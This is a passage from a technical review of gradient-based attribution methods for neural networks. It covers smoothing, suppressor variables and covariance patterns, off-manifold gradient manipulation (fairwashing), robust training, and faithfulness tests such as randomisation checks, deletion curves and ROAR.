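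Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2019 that replacing ReLU with softplus only while computing the explanation works well with β near 1 and needs one pass through the network, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad. Both methods largely restored the original maps of manipulated photographs, and both were harder to manipulate directly. For a single unit, the softplus gradient equals SmoothGrad's average for a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. There is no such proof for deeper networks, although the two methods' maps look similar.

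*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives another interpretation of softplus gradients, as the result of letting every unit be partly on and partly off. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also softens the on-or-off decision with a formula instead of repeated sampling.

The softened network can differ considerably from the original. At t = −0.5, ReLU has a slope of 0, but softplus with β = 1 has a slope of 0.38. At t = 0, softplus outputs 0.69, while ReLU outputs 0. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) notes that these shifts accumulate. Applying softplus n times to an input of zero gives ln(n + 1)/β, or 3.9 for n = 50 and β = 1. Before using an explanation from the softened network, one should at least check that it makes the same predictions as the original network.

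A central difference with a larger step changes neither the network nor its units, and the step size explicitly sets how far the input moves. But it is too slow for scoring every pixel of an image, so it suits tabular data or a few chosen directions better. It can also miss a response narrower than the step. If a network outputs 1 when a measurement is within 0.2 of normal and 0 otherwise, a step of 0.5 gives a slope of zero at the normal value, because both comparison points lie outside the band.

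### What a smoothed explanation leaves out

The main objection to all these remedies is that they explain a smoothed function, while the decision came from the original one. This matters most when small changes are the concern. Suppose a logit difference is the sum of a and 100 ripples, 0.1 sin(100bᵢ), each with its own input bᵢ. The ripples together account for a third of the variance. But moving each bᵢ to its nearest peak, at most 0.032 away, raises the sum of the ripples to 10, ten times the standard deviation of a. Smoothing the gradient hides this weakness, which is visible in the plain gradient.

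Real networks have weaknesses of this kind. When Srinivas and colleagues altered CIFAR-100 photographs by a distance of at most 0.1 in input space, in directions chosen to cause errors, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 77% to 38%. Some of what looks like noise in a gradient map may therefore accurately show which input changes would fool the network.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures what smoothing loses by the "explanation gap", the squared distance between the gradients of the original and smoothed functions, summed over the data. For the single ripple, smoothing removes an average of 50 out of a total squared gradient of 51. By this measure the smoothed explanation is almost entirely unfaithful, although the smoothed function's output differs from the original by at most about 0.1. An explanation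 can be accurate about changes of size 1 and wrong about changes of size 0.01, so anyone reporting one needs to state which size of change it describes.

The smoothed function is usually not available in explicit form, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from the maps. They rank each map's pixels and compute the average spatial frequency, which is higher for grainier maps. Their estimate of the gap is the difference in this frequency between the plain gradient and another method. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer that processes images in patches.

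| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 27% |
| Same design trained with softplus, Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | under 1% |

SmoothGrad changed the first network's maps considerably but barely changed the transformer's, so the problem may be milder in newer architectures than the experiments of 2017 to 2019 suggest.

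However, the measure is a weak test of faithfulness because it does not depend on where the highlighted pixels are. Moving a highlighted patch from the dog to the sky would leave the frequency unchanged. A large difference in frequency shows that smoothing altered the map, but two maps with similar frequencies may still highlight different parts of the image.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained networks that differed only in β, on four image datasets with ten random seeds each. Networks with rounder units consistently had less grainy plain gradients. This supports the view that the grain reflects the function the network learned and is not an artefact of differentiation. Their theoretical argument for the link approximates networks by kernel methods, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

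### Training a smoother network

If the network is smooth, its plain gradient needs no smoothing and the explanation gap is zero. In a 2020 study, Dombrowski and colleagues tested weight decay, softplus units and a penalty on the Hessian as ways to make a network smooth. They added noise of 2.5% of the pixel range to CIFAR-10 photographs and correlated the gradient maps before and after. Combining all three methods raised the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.73 for plain gradients and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients. Accuracy dropped slightly when the softplus parameter β was below 5, and sharply when the weight-decay coefficient exceeded 0.01.

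Srinivas and colleagues use normalised curvature, the size of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. This division prevents a network from appearing smoother merely because its outputs are on a smaller scale. Their low-curvature network uses a shifted softplus that outputs 0 at 0, learns the softplus's β parameter under a penalty, and limits how much each layer can stretch its input. They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-100, differentiating the training loss rather than a logit.

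| Training method | Accuracy | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% | 19.7 | 271 | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 77.4% | 18.1 | 70 | 100 |
| Low curvature | 77.3% | 22.0 | 70 | 160 |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 9.9 | 25 | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 8.0 | 64 | 500 |

Softplus with weight decay achieved most of the reduction in curvature without adding training time. Combining them with a gradient penalty reduced curvature by a factor of almost 11 with hardly any loss of accuracy, but training took 3.5 times as long. These methods are useful to someone still choosing a network, but they can't explain a decision an existing network has already made, because retraining produces a different function.

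Even low curvature guarantees an accurate linear prediction only over short distances. By Taylor's theorem, the prediction's error is at most about half the normalised curvature times the step length, measured as a fraction of the largest change the gradient predicts for any step of that length. To guarantee an error below 10%, the step can be at most about 0.0007 for the standard network and 0.008 for the smoothest one. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR photograph, the longer step changes each by about 0.00014, far less than one brightness level, which is 0.004 if pixels run from 0 to 1. The bound covers the most curved direction, though, and the network may be much closer to linear in the directions that matter for an explanation.

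### Comparing predicted and actual changes

It is therefore better to measure how far from an input the gradient stays accurate than to rely on a bound. This measurement requires only the network, its gradients and a sample of inputs.

1. Choose the directions to test, such as the leading eigenvectors of M, the highest-scoring features and a few random directions for comparison.
2. Choose step sizes s from very small up to the standard deviation of the data along each direction v.
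3. At each input x, compute the predicted change s∇f(x)·v and the actual change f(x + sv) − f(x). Repeat with −s.
4. For each step size, take the root mean square over inputs of the predicted change, the actual change and the difference between them.
5. Report the largest step at which the error stays below a chosen share of the actual change, such as 20%, and compare it with how much the data vary along v.

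The difference in step 4 is necessary because predicted and actual changes can have similar average sizes and still disagree at individual inputs. For the ripple function, the results are:

| Step | Along a, predicted and actual | Along b, predicted | Along b, actual | Along b, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.8 |
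| 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.04 | 7 |

At a step of 0.01, the predicted and actual changes along b both average about 0.07, but the typical prediction error is already half that size. At 0.1, b still has a larger actual effect than a, but a's is larger for every step above about 0.14, so each ranking is correct for its own range of steps.

If the prediction holds up to the step size of interest, the plain gradient is adequate and smoothing would only add error. If it fails at much smaller steps, the actual changes divided by s are a better basis for ranking directions, and the gradient should be reported only as a measure of sensitivity to small changes. At very small steps, rounding errors can swamp the actual change, so the calculation should use double precision. At large steps, x + sv may no longer resemble any real input, and the network's output there may reveal little about its behavior on real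 data.

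## Correlated features and directions the data never take

A gradient can be misleading about the data even when it predicts a network's response to every small change in the input. This can happen when features are correlated, because the network can use one feature to correct another. It can also happen because real data hardly vary in some directions, so training barely constrains the gradient along them.

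### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is x₁ = y + n, where n is noise, and the second is x₂ = n, perhaps from a separate sensor that picks up only the noise. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals y, so it classifies every input correctly. Its gradient is (1, −1), which gives x₂ half the total score even though x₂ is independent of the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

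If the noise is standard normal, the sign of x₁ alone gives the right class 84% of the time. The suppressor x₂ alone does no better than chance, but subtracting it from x₁ raises the accuracy to 100%.

A suppressor can rank first. If the sensor recorded n/3, the best rule would be x₁ − 3x₂, with the gradient (1, −3). Standardising the features puts x₁ first, but the suppressor x₂ still gets credit. For noise with standard deviation σ, the standardised scores are √(1 + σ²) for x₁ and σ for x₂, or 3.16 and 3 when σ = 3.

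*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example in which diabetes raises blood glucose by 40 and each unit of carbohydrate at breakfast raises it by 0.4. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they eat for breakfast. But at a glucose reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is 93% after an average breakfast of 60 units and 2% after a large one of 100, because the large breakfast explains the high reading. An accurate classifier therefore has a negative gradient for carbohydrate. Someone who read this gradient as a fact about the disease would wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

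### From weights to patterns

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models. It multiplies the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the features. With standard normal noise, the rows of Σ in the sensor example are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so

Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

The result is called a pattern. Each of its entries is the covariance between one feature and the model's output. The suppressor's entry is zero because the output is y, which is independent of n.

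Brain researchers use this correction because nearby sensors share noise. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings, where a decoder often gives weight to sources that carry no relevant signal and only help cancel noise.

Whitening multiplies the gradient by Σ^(1/2) instead of Σ. In the example this gives (2, −1)/√5, so the suppressor still gets half as much weight as x₁. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five whitening and related transforms with sixteen attribution methods on small images of geometric shapes. They smoothed the background noise so that pixels around a shape could act as suppressors. Three of the transforms brought the average scores almost back to the level for uncorrelated noise, but the gains varied widely between attribution methods.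 Partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part of it that the other features cannot predict, was the only transform that removed the suppressor in a two-feature example, but it was among the weakest on the images. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection.

The pattern can miss inputs that the classifier depends on, because covariance measures only linear association. For the earlier example 2ab, the pattern is (0, 0), although the two inputs together determine the decision.

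### Which attribution methods credit suppressors

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the outputs of a range of explanation methods for the best linear classifier on two features with correlated noise, where only the first feature depends on the label.

| Method | Credits the suppressor? |
|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME, integrated gradients | Yes |
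| SHAP, whether it ignores or preserves correlations | Yes |
| Permutation importance (the rise in error after shuffling a feature) | Yes |
| Pixel flipping (the rise in error after removing a feature) | Yes |
| Counterfactuals (the nearest input with a different decision) | Yes |
| Pattern | No |
| M-plots (the average output at each value of a feature) | No |
| FIRM (the standard deviation of that average) | No |
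| Shapley values for the share of variance explained, computed from one model | No |

The printed formula for integrated gradients contains squares that a linear function should not produce, but the correct formula also credits the suppressor.

Wilming and colleagues attribute the favourable results to methods that use the correlations in the data. Using the correlations is not sufficient, because the correlation-preserving version of SHAP can still give most of the credit to a suppressor. In the sensor example, suppose y = 1 and n = −2, so that x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2. Given x₁ alone, the expected output is −0.76, because a negative x₁ makes the wrong label more likely. The expected output is 0 given x₂ alone and 1 given both. Averaging over the two orders of adding the features gives 0.12 to x₁ and 0.88 to x₂, the suppressor.

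This credit is reasonable if it measures what each feature adds to the others, since the noise reading reveals that y is 1. Wilming and colleagues use a narrower criterion, following *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) in requiring an important feature to be statistically dependent on the label by itself. "True of the data" can therefore mean informative alone or informative in combination with other features, and a suppressor is informative only in combination.

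### Whether the credit is an error

Crediting the suppressor is an error about the data but not about the model, because the network does use the suppressor. If the noise sensor starts to read 2 too high, the output becomes y − 2, and the classifier predicts −1 for every input. An engineer can see this risk in the gradient (1, −1), whereas the pattern (1, 0) would suggest that the sensor could fail safely. A scientist who wants to know which sensor responds to the label needs the pattern instead.

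The pattern makes the opposite error about the model. If we add a third feature, x₃ = y + m, where m is separate noise, and keep the classifier x₁ − x₂, the covariance of x₃ with the output is 1. The pattern then becomes (1, 0, 1), which has a nonzero entry for a feature that the classifier ignores.

The choice of standard matters most when a decision depends on a feature it should not use. *Feature salience* (2026) mentions models that use protected attributes for suppression. If x₂ were gender, the pattern would give it a score of zero even though changing it could reverse the decision, so an audit for discrimination should not rely on the pattern alone.

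### Corrections for nonlinear networks

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the pattern to single decisions with a method called PatternLocal.

1. Fit a linear approximation to the network around the input x, for example with LIME or the gradient. Call its weights w.
2. Give each training example a weight that falls with its distance from x.
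3. Compute the weighted covariance of each feature with the approximation's output, and divide by the weighted variance of that output plus a small constant.

The method uses the approximation's output instead of the true labels because the labels would explain the task and not the network.

One test case has features x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent and normal. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, so x₃ is a suppressor, meaning that it is independent of the label but can be used to remove d from x₁ and x₂. The network's score before taking the sign is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so x₃ ranks first by magnitude. Multiplying the gradient by the features' covariance matrix gives (−1, 1, 0), which assigns no importance to x₃.

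Gjølbye and colleagues state that the correction works for any neighbourhood that weights all directions equally, but their proof uses the covariance of the whole dataset. Giving more weight to nearby examples changes the covariance. If s₁, s₂ and d all have variance 1 and the weights follow a normal curve with standard deviation h, the suppressor scores a fifth as much as x₁ at h = 3, the same as x₁ at h = 1, and 1.8 times as much at h = 0.3. In a small enough neighbourhood, the weighted data vary almost equally in every direction, and the correction returns the plain gradient. The correction therefore needs a wide neighbourhood, which may be too wide for a linear approximation to be faithful.

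On 64 × 64 images of shapes with smoothed noise, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the label depended on a combination of two shapes. It also beat them when the shapes could appear anywhere in the image, but in that case simple edge detectors, which ignore the network, did as well or better.

The results for brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The table shows how far the scores would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, and the share of the total score that fell outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. "Top scores" are those above 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1.

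| Method | Distance, all scores | Distance, top scores | Outside lesions, all scores | Outside lesions, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

PatternLocal had the smallest distance only for the top scores, and integrated gradients placed more of the total score inside the lesions on both measures. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole patches of the image, which limited their precision. Gjølbye and colleagues chose PatternLocal's settings, including the neighbourhood's width, by comparing its scores with the known answers on separate images, but someone explaining a real network has no known answers to compare with.

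Martin and Haufe instead use causal knowledge to correct Shapley values. Ordinary Shapley values compare predictions given the observed values of other features, whereas theirs compare the predictions that would result if someone set those values by intervention. Setting a patient's glucose directly would break its link to breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast therefore gets no credit, and its usefulness in interpreting the glucose reading counts towards glucose.

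They argue that scoring one feature at a time, which also avoids suppressors, is not enough because it misses combinations of features. Their example is the product of two features that are each 0 or 1, but each feature is informative on its own. The example does work with values of −1 and 1.

Their method requires a correct causal diagram, and the number of feature combinations to evaluate doubles with each added feature. It also fits new models to the data instead of examining an existing network, so its results can be true of the data but cannot show what a particular network depends on.

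### Directions the data never take

Training determines a suppressor's weight because the suppressor varies in the data, but the weight along a direction the data never take can be arbitrary. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes as a feature, and every applicant pays exactly 40% of income in tax. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision.

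| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the original score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient of the altered score | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

The altered score appears to depend almost entirely on finances when judged by its gradient. Averaging over applicants does not correct this impression, because the gradient is the same for all of them. The leading eigenvector of the averaged matrix M points almost exactly along a direction in which applicants do not differ.

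The same argument applies to nonlinear networks if the data lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A function's values on the surface determine its derivatives along the surface but not across it. Anders and colleagues prove that, for any choice of derivatives across the surface, there is a smooth function that has those derivatives and agrees with the original everywhere on the surface. Unlike adding the same function to every logit, changing these derivatives can also change the gradients of logit differences, so centring the logits does not remove the ambiguity.

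In experiments on two sets of small greyscale images and CIFAR-10, image classifiers were retrained to keep their original outputs while making every gradient map look like the number 42. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the new maps scored about 0.8 against the target. The mean squared change in the output probabilities was about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The manipulation also worked on test images, and a single altered network manipulated gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients together.

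Gradients along directions the data never take can be arbitrary even when nobody tampers with the network. In the first layer, each training example changes a weight in proportion to the value of the pixel it multiplies. If a pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image, its weights keep their random starting values unless training includes weight decay. The gradient for that pixel then describes the network correctly, but mostly reflects those random values.

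### Why robustly trained networks have meaningful gradients

The gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while those of networks trained to resist small input changes tend to outline the object. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute this to a difference in how sensitive the networks are to input changes in directions the data never take.

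The gradient has a part along the data surface and a part perpendicular to it. If small random noise is equally strong in all directions, the mean squared change in output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If that noise is restricted to off-data directions, the change is proportional to the squared length of the perpendicular part. The ratio of the second change to the first is therefore the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and Srinivas and colleagues approximate the data surface with 128 dimensions, so a gradient in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length off the data.

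Robust training can lower that share. A penalty on the gradient's length shrinks both parts of the gradient, but the network needs the part along the surface to separate the classes, while it can lose the part off the surface without making more errors on the training data. Srinivas and colleagues argue for this explanation but do not prove it.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, several kinds of robust training and ten random seeds. They measured how much the output changed under noise along the surface and across it. They compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator whose gradients point toward more typical images. The results fell into three ranges.

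| Strength of robust training | Sensitivity off the data | Sensitivity along the data | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Higher than along the data | Roughly unchanged | High | Low |
| Intermediate | Lower than along the data | Roughly unchanged | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

The pattern was similar across training methods, which supports the explanation. However, the similarity measure is a proxy for human judgement, and nobody asked people which gradients they found meaningful.

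Srinivas and colleagues also claim that the best possible classifier has zero gradient for any part of the input that is independent of the label. The sensor example contradicts this, because its best classifier has the gradient (1, −1). Their proof treats the uninformative part as independent of the rest of the input within each class. That may be true of the randomly placed letter next to a digit in one of their experiments, but it is not true of a suppressor.

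Robust training can still reduce reliance on a suppressor. Suppose we train a linear model on the sensor example, with standard normal noise, to minimise mean squared error plus λ times the squared length of the model's gradient.

| λ | Gradient, scaled so that its first entry is 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 100% |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 98% |
| 9 | (1, −0.1) | 87% |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 84% |

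As the penalty grows, the gradient approaches the pattern. The gradient describes the data better because the model has stopped using the suppressor, which also makes the model less accurate. A robust network's gradients therefore do not explain the decisions of an ordinary network trained on the same data.

### Projecting gradients onto the data

To explain an existing network, Anders and colleagues project its gradient at each input onto the directions in which the data vary, which removes the off-data part. They estimate these directions either by fitting a flat surface to the nearest training examples or from the Jacobian of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. In the bank example, the projected gradients of the original and altered scores are both about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), so the discrimination is visible again. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance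 matrix also removes the manipulation, because the features have no variance along the added direction.

The projected maps were less noisy and much harder to manipulate, even when Anders and colleagues trained a network specifically to manipulate them. The main practical obstacle is estimating the directions, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10 and is harder for larger images.

Projection can also hide real dependence. Any two networks that agree on the whole data surface have the same projected gradients, however differently they behave elsewhere. If a tax credit lowers one applicant's taxes by 0.01, the bank's altered score rises by 10, while switching gender changes it by only 1.8. The unprojected gradient correctly predicts this, but the projected gradient does not. Similarly, if someone has trained a network to respond to a small sticker that never appears in ordinary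 photographs, projection may remove that response from the explanation. To find out how a network handles unusual inputs, one should use the full gradient and test it on them.

Real data also rarely lie exactly on a thin surface, so the analyst has to choose how little variation to treat as none. In the sensor example with σ = 3, the direction in which both features rise together holds 97% of the variance. A rule that keeps 95% of the variance would keep only that direction and discard more than 99.9% of the gradient's squared length, even though the other direction determines the label. The classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 57% on the projected inputs, which reveals the mistake.

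## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Running a classifier on projected inputs, as in the sensor example, checks an attribution against the network's behaviour. Other tests also change the network or its input and check whether the result fits the attribution. A good score proves much more on some tests than on others, and a method can pass the weakest by returning random noise.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

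An attribution that describes a network should change when the network does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this in two ways. In the first test, they replace a trained network's weights with random values, one layer after another from the output down, and compare the attribution maps before and after. In the second, they train a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it fits more than 95% of the training examples, and compare its maps with those of the original. If a method's maps stay the same, they cannot show what the network learned.

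Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both of the tests that guided backpropagation failed. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. In an ImageNet classifier, the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation between absolute scores stayed much higher, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

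This happens because, with a black baseline, both methods give black pixels a score of zero in any network. If 80% of an image's pixels are black and two networks have unrelated gradients, the rank correlation between their absolute scores is still about 0.98, but the correlation between their signed scores is about zero.

A saliency method can also fail a randomization test because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in an MNIST image. A random network may preserve enough of the image for its map to outline the digit. The correct map for a trained network also outlines the digit, so the two maps can agree even if the method works.

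Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a correct map would differ from an outline of everything in the image. In one, they deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, each image joined two photographs, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation's maps for the trained network differed clearly from those for a random network, and in the joined images they marked the relevant photograph. These are example maps judged by eye, but they show that guided backpropagation depends on the weights in at least some tasks. For the networks where its maps did stay the same, the maps still cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

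*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. First, the usual similarity measure depends on the covariance between the maps before and after randomisation, so a method that returns fresh random noise scores close to the best possible. This favours the noise-like gradients of deep ReLU networks. Second, the test leaves the early layers trained until the end. If these layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank even after the later layers are randomised. In a network with skip connections, randomising one late layer left the 1,000 logits clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not change much in that case either.

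Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of images and measured how the output changed. By this test, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also clearly beat those three methods. LRP passes the output back through the network, giving each unit a share according to its contribution to the next layer.

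The randomisation test is therefore useful for rejecting a method but not for ranking those that pass. It is more informative with a control that compares two maps from the same trained network at almost identical inputs. If these maps already differ, low similarity after randomisation is no evidence that the method depends on the weights.

### Deleting and inserting features

A more direct test is to change the features that an attribution marks. For a deletion curve, researchers remove features from an input, highest-scoring first, and plot the output, usually the probability of the class the network first predicted. For an insertion curve, they start from a blank or blurred input and restore the features in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve should fall quickly and the insertion curve should rise quickly, so researchers often report the area under the insertion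 curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

The wrong feature can do better on this score even without complications from images. Suppose the output is max(0.6a, min(b, c)), all three inputs are 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. The output is 1 because b and c are both 1, so removing a alone does not change it.

| Order of importance | Average output during insertion | Average output during deletion | Difference |
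|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| b, a, c | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| b, c, a | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The order that starts with a gets the best difference. Taken one at a time, a produces more output than b or c, but the best pair is b and c, so no single ranking is best at both sizes.

Deletion tests also use altered images unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there. The first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images. A deletion curve correctly describes how the network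 responds to them, but training constrains that response as little as it constrains gradients in off-data directions. The curve may therefore reveal little about which features matter in an ordinary photograph.

### Training a method to score well

If these curves measured faithfulness well, the best attribution would be the one that optimises them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows this reasoning and trains a second network to rank an image's pixels from the classifier's internal activations. Each training step keeps the top k pixels, with k chosen at random, and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy. It then adjusts the ranking to raise the probability of the class the classifier predicted for the intact image.

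They trained this method, Ra-NEM, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others, with four classifiers. The table gives the average insertion area minus deletion area. RISE scores pixels by covering random parts of the image.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.422 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 |
| Gradient | 0.294 |

Ra-NEM came first on three of the four classifiers and fifth on the other. The scores depended on the replacement used. On one classifier, Ra-NEM's lead over RISE was 0.20 when the replacement was zeros but only 0.06 when it was blur, although the order of the methods stayed the same.

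A method trained on these curves should do well on them, so its win is weak evidence that it explains the classifiers better. The second network could learn which patches make a classifier confident when the rest of the image is blank, whether or not the classifier depends on them in the intact photograph. In the example with three inputs, optimising the score would rank *a* first.

The results show that ranking pixels by plain gradients is much worse for deletion than the best possible ranking. The gradients can still be faithful as sensitivities, because deleting a pixel is a much larger change than the ones a gradient describes.

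Møller and colleagues also found that Ra-NEM's maps changed when they randomised the classifier's weights. On a ResNet-50, replacing 17% of the input with zeros, in the order Ra-NEM ranked it, was enough to change the prediction, compared with 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients. But this is another deletion test with zeros, so it is not independent of what Ra-NEM learned to do.

The paper also describes insertion and deletion as equivalent when both use the same replacement. This is true of its formula, which removes the least important features first, but not of the usual deletion curve. In the three-input example, the best order is a, b, c for insertion and b, a, c for deletion.

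### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar inputs by retraining. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps.

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each setting.
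4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the more informative the removed pixels were.

On ImageNet and on datasets of food and bird photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

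Part of the failure probably comes from the scores' signs. Squaring the basic methods' scores, without any averaging, made the methods perform slightly better than random. Squaring changes a ranking mainly by moving strongly negative scores to the top, so the original rankings seem to have put pixels with large negative derivatives last, even though the network is just as sensitive to them as to pixels with equally large positive derivatives.

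When the scores are gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared is the diagonal of the averaged matrix M, computed over noisy copies of one input rather than a dataset. VarGrad is the diagonal of the gradients' covariance matrix. Their success fits the earlier argument for averaging outer products, because squares cannot cancel when averaged.

However, some of their lead may come from the shape of their maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A retrained network can often fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours, which it cannot do for a whole patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing alone improved one method's ROAR result on CIFAR-10. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR is persistently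 biased towards blurry maps.

A more basic limitation is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attribution. This matters in Hooker and colleagues' own test case, where they generated data with 16 inputs. Only four carried information about the label, and all 16 contained a multiple of the same noise. When they removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they started to remove the informative inputs.

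The 12 inputs are suppressors. The best linear model uses them to cancel the shared noise, so it depends on them. The test without retraining therefore correctly shows what the original model depends on, although Hooker and colleagues conclude that it wrongly rewards a bad ranking. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative inputs alone, so ROAR correctly shows which inputs the task requires.

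Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran a simpler retraining test on face photographs. They kept only the 2% of input values ranked highest by a trained network's first-layer product WᵀW, and trained new networks on these. Accuracy consistently rose. They used the same mask for every photograph, so its outline could not reveal the class, as the outlines of ROAR's separate masks can. A random 2% would be a useful comparison, because networks can do well with few pixels. When Hooker and colleagues kept the top pixels instead of removing them, all the methods scored about the same.

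### Gradients that mark where a feature could appear

ROAR tests only the top of a ranking, but a ranking should also put uninformative pixels at the bottom. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) train one network on the top-scoring k% of each image's pixels and another on the bottom-scoring k%. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the low-ranked pixels were more informative.

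They ranked pixels by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit, for ordinary and robustly trained networks.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, fully connected | Positive | Positive, and considerably higher |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST), fully connected | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |
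| ImageNet in ten classes, ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Mostly positive |

On house numbers, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher when k was 10%. Training against larger input changes raised the scores further. The results also held for gradients of the training loss, so a function added to every logit does not explain them.

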